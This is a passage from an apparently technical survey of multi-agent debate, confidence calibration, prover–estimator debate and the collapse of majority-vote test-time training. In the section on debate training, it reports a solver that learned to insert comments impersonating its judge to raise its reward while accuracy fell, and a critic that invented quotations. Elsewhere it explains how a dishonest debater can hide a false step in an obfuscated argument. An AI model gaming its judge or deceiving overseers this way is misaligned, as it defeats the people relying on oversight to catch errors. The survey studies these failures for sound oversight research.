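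If an agent finds a false argument more convincing than a true one, $\delta$ in the equation is negative and the discussion makes the agent less accurate. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 controlled study of logical reasoning in which Haolun Wu and colleagues argue that language models have trouble recognising and disregarding poor contributions.

Liu and colleagues train models in this skill on mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, reads two of them, and answers again. It is rewarded for correct answers both before and after reading. Training improved the models' accuracy both in debates and when they worked alone. The theory assumes a positive $\delta$ and doesn't show that such training produces one on new kinds of questions.

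Starting with diverse answers is the only one of the three changes that needs no labels. Zhu and colleagues sample ten answers and start the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Diversity improves only the starting point, because each round of debate still leaves expected belief unchanged.

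Choosing for diversity also discards information about confidence. If eight of the ten answers are A, one is B and one is C, the chosen five will be three A's, one B and one C, so A's share falls from 80% to 60% without any new evidence against it. The theorem behind the method assumes that more distinct answers never make success less likely. This may be false on easy questions, where most additional answers are probably wrong. Diverse starts were more accurate than a vote in eight of 12 comparisons, but they were more than two points less accurate on MMLU for both models. The method also used ten samples per question, while the vote used five.

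### When the right answer loses

In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) looked at debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 in which only one model was right at first. Fewer than half of these debates ended with both models on the correct answer. Picking one of the two initial answers at random would be right half the time, although some of the other debates ended in disagreement rather than a shared error.

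Pressure to disagree can be as harmful as pressure to conform. Lin and Hooi also tested an earlier system in which one agent must oppose the other's answer. The opposing agent gave wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly by itself. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 72% and 68% alone but 65% in this system.

In Lin and Hooi's system, ConfMAD, two models take turns speaking and show each other their confidence. If they still disagree at the end, the more confident model's answer wins. Before the debate, Lin and Hooi adjust each model's confidence scale using questions with known answers. On MMLU, showing confidence after Platt scaling raised accuracy from 78% to 83% with Llama as the partner, and from 81% to 84% with Phi-4.

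Debates that used Platt scaling were more accurate than the same debates with unadjusted confidence in 12 of 16 comparisons, less accurate in three and equally accurate in one. Six of the gains were larger than two points. Platt scaling can't change how one model's answers rank by confidence, but it can change which of two models appears more confident. Without it, a model that always reports 95% confidence would win every dispute with a model that reports 80%, however often it was wrong.

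The ablation measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether ConfMAD's final confidence is calibrated. Lin and Hooi also checked how often the right model had the higher confidence when GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed on MMLU and one of them was right. The result suggests that confidence becomes less informative as the debate goes on.

| Confidence based on word probabilities | Before the exchange | After one round |
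|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 61% | 27% |
| After temperature scaling | 68% | 59% |
| After Platt scaling | 67% | 57% |

Part of the decline is probably a selection effect, because the models settle the easier disputes first and keep disagreeing about the harder ones. Lin and Hooi also fitted the adjustments only to answers from before the exchange, and the same score may mean something different once a model has read its opponent's argument.

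### Combining confidences after a debate

A debate between two agents produces four answers, each with a confidence, because both agents answer before and after the exchange. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, ask how to combine these into a single confidence for the group. They tested 30 pairs of models, six on each of five tasks, with one round of debate.

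Plain debate scored 3–8 F1 points below the better single model on four of the five tasks: yes/no questions about a text, two tests of recognising an author's stance, and a test of recognising hate speech. On the fifth, MMLU, it scored four points higher. Elahi and colleagues also retested ConfMAD, which scored within one point of plain debate on every task. The gains that Lin and Hooi found may therefore depend on their models or on questions with clear-cut answers.

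In Elahi and colleagues' main method, each agent switches to its new answer only if the debate raised its confidence by more than a set threshold. The method then combines the confidences that go with the two agents' chosen answers. If the agents agree, it starts from the multiplication rule that Kong and Schoenebeck use for independent evidence, which turns two confidences of 0.8 into 0.94.

The combined confidences were too high because the agents had just read each other's reasoning, so their evidence wasn't independent. To correct this, Elahi and colleagues convert each confidence into log-odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, add them, and multiply the sum by a discount $w$. If two agents are each 0.8 confident, $w = 1$ gives a combined confidence of 0.94, while $w = 0.5$ gives 0.8, as if the second agent had only repeated the first.

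The discount that worked best on labelled questions was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. At that median, two agreeing agents provided about 1.3 times as much evidence as one, so two confidences of 0.8 combine to 0.86. The discount may also correct for other sources of overconfidence, however. It lowered average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 for confidence based on word probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence.

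The combined confidence also ranked answers better than the confidence of a single model or of one agent after a debate. Combining only the pre-debate confidences worked less well, so the exchange added useful information. This is consistent with the poor results of plain debate, because the threshold lets an agent ignore an exchange that left it less sure.

All of this depends on labels, because Elahi and colleagues used questions with known answers to calibrate each model and to choose the thresholds and the discount. Since the same discount applies to every agreement, it can make unanimous answers less overconfident on average but can't identify the ones that rest on a shared misconception.

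### How often current models change their answers

Most of these experiments used small or older models. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) studied newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. In groups of two or three, the models discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues, and Qian told them at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

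The instructions had a large effect on the models' replies. Friendly replies strongly agreed with the previous speaker 71–96% of the time, compared with only 10–19% for hostile ones. The models' own answers rarely changed. In debates between two models, a model chose a different option after 4–5% of turns, and across all the groups, 92–97% of final choices matched the initial ones. Mixing models from different developers led to more open disagreement but not to more changed answers.

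Qian also secretly instructed one model to argue against its partner's conclusion. The partner then expressed disagreement in 76% of its replies, up from 26%, but it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the intervention. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, because a model can give a different answer when it is simply asked again. In a 2026 study, Xiqi Hao and colleagues tried to isolate this effect by comparing models that reconsider alone with models that see others' positions or full reasoning.

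These results suggest that conformity may be a smaller problem for current models than for earlier ones. They aren't conclusive, because the survey questions had no right answers and a model may be less likely to change an opinion than the result of a calculation. If the members of a group never change their answers, debate can neither spoil correct answers nor fix wrong ones, so the final vote will be about the same as a vote without debate.

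One of Qian's measurements suggests that a model's word probabilities can mislead as a measure of confidence during a debate. Before Qwen3.8-27B had answered, it gave an average probability of 46% to the option it went on to choose. Once its answer was part of the conversation, the probability was 93%. For Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, the probability rose from 78% to 99%. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer, not to the debate. Later objections barely changed the probability, although they made Qwen rate its earlier reasoning less highly.

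Qian argues that models with the same information can learn little from one another, and recommends giving them different information or tools. The proposal has not yet been tested in that setting, but it fits the theoretical model of Shi and colleagues, in which agents gain by exchanging probabilities because each has evidence the other lacks.

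## One learner estimates and another tries to prove it wrong

Agents that only exchange answers have little incentive to look for one another's mistakes, and in the simplest model of such exchanges, their expected belief in the right answer never changes. Competition adds that incentive by rewarding a second learner for showing that the first learner's stated probability is too high or too low. The first learner then does best to state probabilities that its opponent can't exploit. Whether those probabilities are also calibrated depends on which errors the opponent can detect.

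### Judged debate and obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed judged debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides which one wins. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem, because the debaters can narrow their dispute to one small claim that is easy to check. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe one system defending a large change to a program and another attacking it. The two systems trace their disagreement to one function, then to a library the function uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed, so the judge only has to look up the version.

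Irving and his co-authors proved that when debaters play perfectly, a judge can settle problems far harder than any it could solve alone. In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debaters who chose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59% to 89%.

Perfect play assumes that a debater can find any flaw that exists. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a case where this assumption fails, the obfuscated argument, which had come up in debate experiments. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many steps so that one is wrong but neither side can tell which.

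Suppose a large number is the product of two unknown primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A debater can argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and asserting that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that one assertion is false but has only a one in ten chance of picking it. After two more rounds of splitting the chosen range into ten, the chance falls to one in a thousand.

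### How prover–estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the opponent has to do. It no longer has to locate the flaw, only to state how likely each step is to be wrong. One player, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, gives probabilities. What one player gains, the other loses. The debate has $d$ levels of splitting:

1. The prover states whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. The prover gets a small starting reward, which is larger the more the estimator agrees.
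2. The prover says whether the latest estimate is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be false together.
4. A random draw from these probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and therefore whether the claim above them does. The prover earns a reward if the new estimates contradict the old one in the direction it predicted.
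5. The prover picks one subclaim to dispute, and the players return to step 2.
6. At the lowest level, a person checks the disputed claim, and the verdict replaces the random draw.

Let $p$ be the disputed estimate, and let $v$ be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Let $s$ be +1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 for too high and 0 for about right. With $k$ levels left, the prover's reward is

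$$r^k\,s\,(v-p).$$

The constant $r$ is less than 1, so later checks count for more, and the human check counts most.

Suppose the main claim is that at least three of a drug's four trials found a benefit. In fact, all four did. The claim is split once, into one subclaim per trial, and a person can check a subclaim by reading that trial's report. With $r = 0.5$, the starting reward is 0.25 times the estimator's probability. An honest prover says that the claim is true and that any estimate below 100% is too low.

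| Estimator's probabilities | Starting reward | Consistency check | Human check | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim, 100% for each trial | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% for the claim, 60% for each trial | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 20% for the claim, 100% for each trial | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |

An estimator that gives the claim only a 20% chance saves 0.20 at the start but loses 0.40 later. To stay consistent, it must give an 80% chance to outcomes in which at least two trials found nothing. Even if it spreads that doubt evenly over all pairs of trials, its probability that any given trial found something falls to 60%, and the person's verdict shows the error. If it estimates the trials accurately, it contradicts its first estimate.

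The same rules protect an honest estimator from the obfuscated argument. For the number with unknown factors, the estimator gives 0% to the claim that the number is prime and 90% to the claim that any given range is free of factors. Together, the ranges run up to the number's square root and contain exactly one of its two prime factors. A prover that picks a range at random and calls the estimate too low gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The estimator is protected because its probabilities are calibrated, even though it doesn't know where the factor is.

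### Stability, the guarantee and its price

The honest prover's advantage disappears if the main claim depends on too many subclaims. Suppose the claim requires all of eight trials to have found a benefit, with the same $r$. An estimator that gives the claim 20% now only needs an 80% chance that at least one trial found no benefit, so it can give each trial 90%. The prover gets 0.05 at the start and 0.10 from the human check, for a total of 0.15. It would get 0.25 from an honest estimator, so the estimator now does better by lying.

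Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a stability condition. An argument is $\rho$-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most $\epsilon$ changes the main answer with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. The claim about four trials has $\rho = 2$, because two trials must change together to overturn it. The claim about eight has $\rho = 8$. The protocol sets $r = 1/\rho$, which restores the honest prover's advantage but shrinks its reward from 0.25 to 0.016, so training would need many more debates to detect the signal. (A preprint from 2025 defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The 2026 version corrects it.)

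The theorem has two halves. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, it has a strategy that earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. And for every strategy the prover might use, honest or not, some estimator limits its average total to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. In the drug example, a prover that is right on 60% of such questions could earn at most 0.15 plus the margin, while one that is always right would earn 0.25. The second half doesn't need stability. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects true claims but still doesn't reward false ones. This seems the right way round for safety, although it excludes long proofs in which every step matters.

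The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows in proportion to

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

for $q$ subclaims per split and questions of length $n$. The exponential appears because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. The term $q\,2^{3q}$ is about 16,000 for four subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so each split must be small. The margin must also be well below $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which makes deep debates expensive.

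The theorem shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't show that training will find it. The proof builds the estimator by correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth, and each correction uses the true answers. The guarantee applies only to averages over many questions, so the estimator may be wrong about any particular one.

A person judges claims only at the lowest level, and the theorem assumes that the person is always right. The players also need an agreed rule for how the subclaims determine the main claim. Prover–estimator debate is therefore outcome-supervised, although people judge only one small claim per debate instead of the whole answer.

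### What debate does to a judge's confidence

Early experiments tested whether debate helps a judge who lacks information. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk, describes the usual set-up, in which debaters quote from a story of 5,000–8,000 words that the judge can't read. Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Short debates didn't help in 2022, but later studies had better results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate. The benefits were smaller and less consistent when the judge could see all the evidence.

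The best evidence on calibration comes from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. The judges gave an answer and a confidence level before and after questioning either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy.

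| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

The Brier score also falls when judges are right more often. A judge who always stated a confidence equal to the group's accuracy would have scored 0.233 before the debates and 0.210 after them. Higher accuracy therefore explains a little over half of the 0.041 improvement, and the rest must come from better calibration or discrimination. Even after debate, the judges scored worse than this constant forecast and remained overconfident, especially above 80%. Some of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy may come from the scale, which started at 0 even though a person guessing between true and false is right half the time.

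A single adviser hardly changed the judges' accuracy, so almost all of the harm came from distorting their confidence. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points with an adviser and by 10 with a debate. Hearing the other side seems to limit unjustified confidence more than it creates justified confidence.

The comparison between debate and the adviser is less reliable than the changes measured within each. Rahman and colleagues ran the debates second, with 51 of the original 68 judges, chosen partly for their careful reasoning. These judges were no better calibrated at the start, but they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had already practised.

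In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving each person only one session. The questions covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. Part of the gain may be regression to the mean, since a group that starts below 50% by bad luck would improve just by guessing again.

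Confidence after the debate helped to pick out correct answers. In a pooled sample, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 kept only 28% of the answers, of which 75% were right. These judges were still overconfident by at least ten points.

Debate gave mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its version of debate, a critic reads a proposed solution to a programming or logic problem and can agree or disagree with it. This improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge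 checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable ones.

### Training the debaters

The debaters in these experiments were not trained to debate. Competition should help more when debaters learn from winning and losing, but they may learn to fool the judge. An early attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later reported the first success.

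*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate makes it harder for a model to exploit the judge it is trained against. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker, fixed model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a second copy of the solver criticised the solution before the judge voted, and its reward was the remaining share. The researchers used correct answers only for evaluation, not for training.

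Without a critic, the votes became less and less informative. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the votes stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The vote share is in effect a confidence estimate, but Kenton and colleagues measured how well the verdicts separated right from wrong solutions, not whether the vote share was calibrated.

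The result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that players trained with debate will probably exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. This is a serious weakness on problems nobody can mark, because it would be hard to tell whether the restrictions were working.

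The only direct test of prover–estimator debate so far appears to have failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about long passages. A stronger AI model labelled the subclaims, and the estimator learned from those labels under the Brier score. The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their explanation is plausible, since the theorem guarantees only that a good estimator exists, not that training will find one. But models this small may be unable to split a claim sensibly or state a useful probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about how larger models would do.

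### A critic trained to disagree

For classifiers, Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg introduced a simpler contest in 2023, in which the critic doesn't have to argue. It estimates an upper bound on a classifier's error rate on new, unlabelled data. They train a critic to give the same answers as the classifier on old, labelled data and to disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. If the critic still disagrees only slightly more on the new data than on the old, the classifier's error rate probably hasn't risen much.

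Let $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ be the model's error rates, and let $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ be how often the critic disagrees with it. A critic that always gave the true answer would disagree exactly when the model was wrong, so its disagreement would rise by $e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}$. If the trained critic's disagreement rises by at least as much, then

$$e_{\text{new}} \le e_{\text{old}} + (d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}}).$$

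The difference in brackets is the disagreement discrepancy. Suppose the model is wrong on 8% of the old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old data and 17% of the new. The discrepancy is 17 − 2 = 15 percentage points, so the model's error rate on the new data is at most 8 + 15 = 23%.

With finite samples, the bound needs an allowance for chance. For $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled examples that the critic didn't train on, the following allowance makes the bound hold with probability $1-\delta$:

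$$\sqrt{\frac{(n+4m)\ln(1/\delta)}{2nm}}.$$

With 10,000 of each and $\delta = 0.05$, this adds 2.7 percentage points.

The method still needs marked answers to calculate $e_{\text{old}}$, but it needs none from the new data. It mainly assumes that the critic can find at least as much extra disagreement as the true answers would produce. Rosenfeld and Garg used a simple critic that takes the model's internal features as input, and reported that this assumption held in practically all of their image classification tests. The bounds were also tight enough to be useful, and on average their accuracy was similar to that of methods that only estimate the error.

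The critic only has to disagree on enough examples, even if they aren't the ones the first learner got wrong. This makes the bound less demanding than a debate, but the critic's objections therefore don't show which answers are wrong. In the example above, a cautious user could give every new answer a confidence of 0.77, which would avoid overconfidence on average but wouldn't separate good answers from bad ones.

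The assumption can fail without warning. If the new questions rest on popular misconceptions but the model represents them with features similar to those of the old questions, a critic that agrees with the model on the old questions must also agree on most of the new ones. The bound would stay close to 8% even if the model were wrong most of the time.

### When both sides believe the same falsehood

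A critic that is free to agree will endorse a mistake it shares. Suppose a proposer is right on 80% of questions, and a critic independently judges 80% of the answers correctly. An endorsed answer is then right with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the critic instead shares the false belief behind half of the proposer's errors, it endorses all of those errors and 20% of the rest, so the probability falls to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.10 + 0.02), or 84%. A judge that still assigns 94% confidence to endorsed answers is then overconfident because of the errors the critic shares with the proposer.

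Assigning one side to object guarantees that someone argues against the shared belief. However, a debater that thinks its own case is false may not know the best argument for it. The judge also learns less from the fact that a critic objected if that critic always objects. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The judge then has to decide from the content of the objection, which is hardest on the questions that need a debate.

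In prover–estimator debate, a shared error survives if the prover never challenges it. Suppose both players give 95% to a false subclaim that a person could check. If the prover calls the estimate about right, nobody gains or loses, and the estimator learns nothing. If the prover called it too high, it would earn 0.95. A prover loses nothing on average by challenging a calibrated estimate, so it could find such errors by sometimes challenging estimates at random, even when its own estimates match the estimator's. These challenges would work like the spot checks that Gao and colleagues proposed for peer prediction, and would also need a trustworthy verdict.

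The judge may hold the false belief too. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to believe something false about the general topic before reading a debate on a specific point. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. Some judges may have treated the belief as a role to play. Adding more copies of the same judge didn't help. When seven copies of Claude discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels that mixed models and assigned personas, they gave up a correct answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time.

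People share misconceptions as well, and the theorem for prover–estimator debate doesn't cover this case because it treats the human verdict as the truth. If the prover, the estimator and the person all accept the same falsehood, the check at the lowest level confirms it, and training rewards the estimator for being confident in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems future protocols need to solve.

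## Why training on consensus can collapse, and what prevents it

Majority-vote training changes the model, whereas voting and debate leave it unchanged. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training makes answers that match it more likely. Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in 2025. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the same questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers. The method creates a feedback loop, because the model learns from its pseudo-labels and then produces the next ones.

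Almost all the evidence on this loop comes from sampling one model many times. The same loop can occur when several different models train on their consensus, although their disagreements may expose some of the errors first.

### What rewarding the majority does

Suppose every question has two possible answers. A model's samples are right 60% of the time on 70% of the questions, and 40% of the time on the rest. A randomly chosen sample is then right 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). With enough samples per question, the majority answer is right on the first group of questions and wrong on the second. Training on the majority answers pushes all the samples towards those answers.

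| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that match the majority | 60% | 100% |
| Samples that are right | 54% | 70% |
| Majority answers that are right | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Confidence here means self-consistency. Before training, answers with a confidence of 0.6 were right 70% of the time and those with a confidence of 0.4 were right 30% of the time, so more confident answers were more likely to be right. After training, every answer has a confidence of 1, including the 30% that are wrong. Accuracy has risen by 16 points, but confidence no longer helps in deciding which answers to check.

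Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates how strongly training pushes a question towards one answer. If the model gives that answer with probability $p$ and votes with three samples, the average push on its log-odds is proportional to

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so training favours whichever answer is already more likely. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the most likely answer goes to 1 under this kind of reward, whether that answer is right or wrong.

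When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. On a question where 40% of samples are right, a vote of three picks the right answer 35% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2%. Haoyu Wang, Ru Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish error from chance variation in the vote, which shrinks exponentially as samples are added, from error due to a wrong majority, which remains. They conclude that the second kind is generally impossible to identify without outside information.

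### What a second model adds

Suppose a second model has gone through the same training and is also right on 70% of the questions. Each model now always agrees with itself, so we can learn about their errors only by comparing the two.

| Questions on which both are wrong | Models agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent errors) | 58% | 84% |
| 20% (partly shared errors) | 80% | 75% |
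| 30% (identical errors) | 100% | 70% |

Agreement between two models is informative when their errors are independent. A user could give the shared answers a confidence of 0.84 and each model's answer to the remaining questions a confidence of 0.5, since exactly one model is right on those. The second model adds no information if it makes the same errors as the first.

As with any two learners, the agreement rate alone doesn't show which row applies. Measured error correlations between language models suggest that the middle row is the most realistic, but its numbers are only illustrative.

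### Gains, then collapse

The example ends with accuracy at 70%, but real training can leave accuracy far below where it started. Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, expected majority-vote training to help as long as the majority is more accurate than a single sample. In the example, the majority's advantage is 16 points at the start and zero at the end. Their models improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. In the extreme case, a model gave the same answer to every problem.

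*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. After 846 steps, the model answered 0 to every problem. In one response, its reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams of sucrose, but its final answer was still 0. All the samples gave the same answer, so they all received the full reward, regardless of whether the model had solved the problem.

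Haoyu Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong, so as agreement with the majority rose towards 100%, accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop was much larger on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, where ordinary TTRL lowered the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

Such failures are common, but across five models and six tests, TTRL finished above its starting accuracy in 23 of 30 cases. It finished below in four and collapsed in three. These figures were measured at the end of training, which is fairer than using the best point because someone without labels wouldn't know when to stop.

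Agreement can also mislead when accuracy doesn't fall. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024. Agreement rose much faster when the model trained on majority votes than when it trained on correct answers, and accuracy levelled off after agreement reached its ceiling. Training on majority votes raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22%, compared with 63% for training on correct answers. The model was trained and tested on the same 30 problems, so part of the 63% may come from memorised answers.

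### Why more questions can make collapse likelier

Bingxiang He and colleagues found in 2026 that label-free training was stable with up to 128 questions but consistently failed with 512 or more. Ding's explanation is that questions share the model's parameters, so training can also strengthen habits that affect every answer, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Looking at each question separately can't explain the failure, because a question's majority doesn't depend on how many other questions there are.

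In the simplest version, each question has the possible answers yes and no. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of answering yes to question $i$, $N$ the number of questions, $\eta$ the size of each training step, and $\lambda$ the strength of the shared habit. Then

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F},$$

where $F$ is the push from the earlier formula and $\overline{F}$ is its average over all questions. The first term moves each question towards its own majority, and the second moves all questions in the same direction. If half of the questions lean towards yes and half towards no, the average starts at zero. Random variation in the samples soon tips it one way, and the tilt then grows as long as most questions are still undecided.

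With more questions, each one receives a smaller share of the training, so its own majority takes longer to become firm. The shared push doesn't slow down in the same way, and therefore has more time to take over. Collapse becomes likely above roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F_{\max}/F_{\text{start}})}$$

questions, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random tilt, $F_{\text{start}}$ the push at the start of training, and $F_{\max}$ the largest push possible. Doubling the strength of the habit cuts the threshold to about a quarter. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and initial majorities of 62%, the threshold was about 540 questions. Above it, agreement still went to 100%, but accuracy fell from its initial level to chance because every question ended with the same answer. If the initial majorities were larger than about 79%, this never happened, however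 many questions there were.

Ding then trained a small neural network to compare the sums of two sets of three digits. The network never collapsed when it was designed so that no shared habit could shift all its answers, but collapse returned when Ding restored the habit. This is good evidence that shared habits can cause collapse, at least in a small network. Measurements taken before training ranked runs well by their risk of collapse, with an AUROC of 0.87, but the predicted risk was much too low on average.

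The theory doesn't cover the collapse of the AIME 2025 run, which used only 30 problems. Wrong majority answers on individual questions are enough to explain it. A small training set therefore protects against a shared habit but not against ordinary mistakes.

### When wrong votes do little harm

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why training on majority votes often works nearly as well as training on correct answers. Each training step combines the updates from a batch of questions into one change to the model. In the models studied, a question's own update caused less than 1% of the change in the answer to that question. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as the other wrong labels.

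Suppose 77 of the 256 questions in a batch have wrong labels, and each wrong label adds an error of size 1 to the update. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they add up to only about 9 (the square root of 77), but if they all point in the same direction, they add up to 77. The signal from the correct labels points in a common direction, so it grows in proportion to the number of questions and can outweigh unrelated errors.

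To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the average direction of the update under various rewards with its direction under correct answers. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the update points away from the correct direction. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Match with correct direction |
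|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct answers, some flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers, some flipped by a shared rule | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct answers, more flipped by the same rule | 31% | −0.13 |

The shared rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. These systematic errors nearly destroyed the direction, while the same number of random errors did not harm it.

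The result also shows that the two-answer example underestimates majority accuracy, because it treats each question separately. In a real model, training on some questions can improve the answers to others. Of 66 difficult mathematics problems on which the majority was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, although the model hadn't trained on those problems. Chance variation in the samples would produce about a third as many.

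However, matching directions at each step didn't produce equally good models. On MATH-500, majority accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority votes and to 84.5% after training on correct answers. One possible reason is that the comparison of directions covers only questions with both right and wrong samples (164 of 256 for the main model). When every sample is wrong, training on correct answers produces no update, but training on majority votes still rewards the most common wrong answer.

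Ding agrees with Wilson and colleagues that errors are dangerous when they have a common direction. Their experiments differ mainly in length of training. The science model that answered 0 to everything had trained for 846 steps, while the comparison with correct answers stopped at 20. Over nine of those 20 steps, the errors from majority votes already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, so they could be harmless at first and become systematic later.

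### Eight safeguards and the errors they miss

A safeguard can slow the feedback loop or bring in evidence from outside it. Slowing the loop may prevent a complete collapse but can't correct a wrong majority.

| Safeguard | What it adds | Shared errors it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining on weak majorities | No reward when samples are divided | Wrong answers that most samples give |
| Encouraging variety | A penalty for uniform answers | Varied answers that are all wrong |
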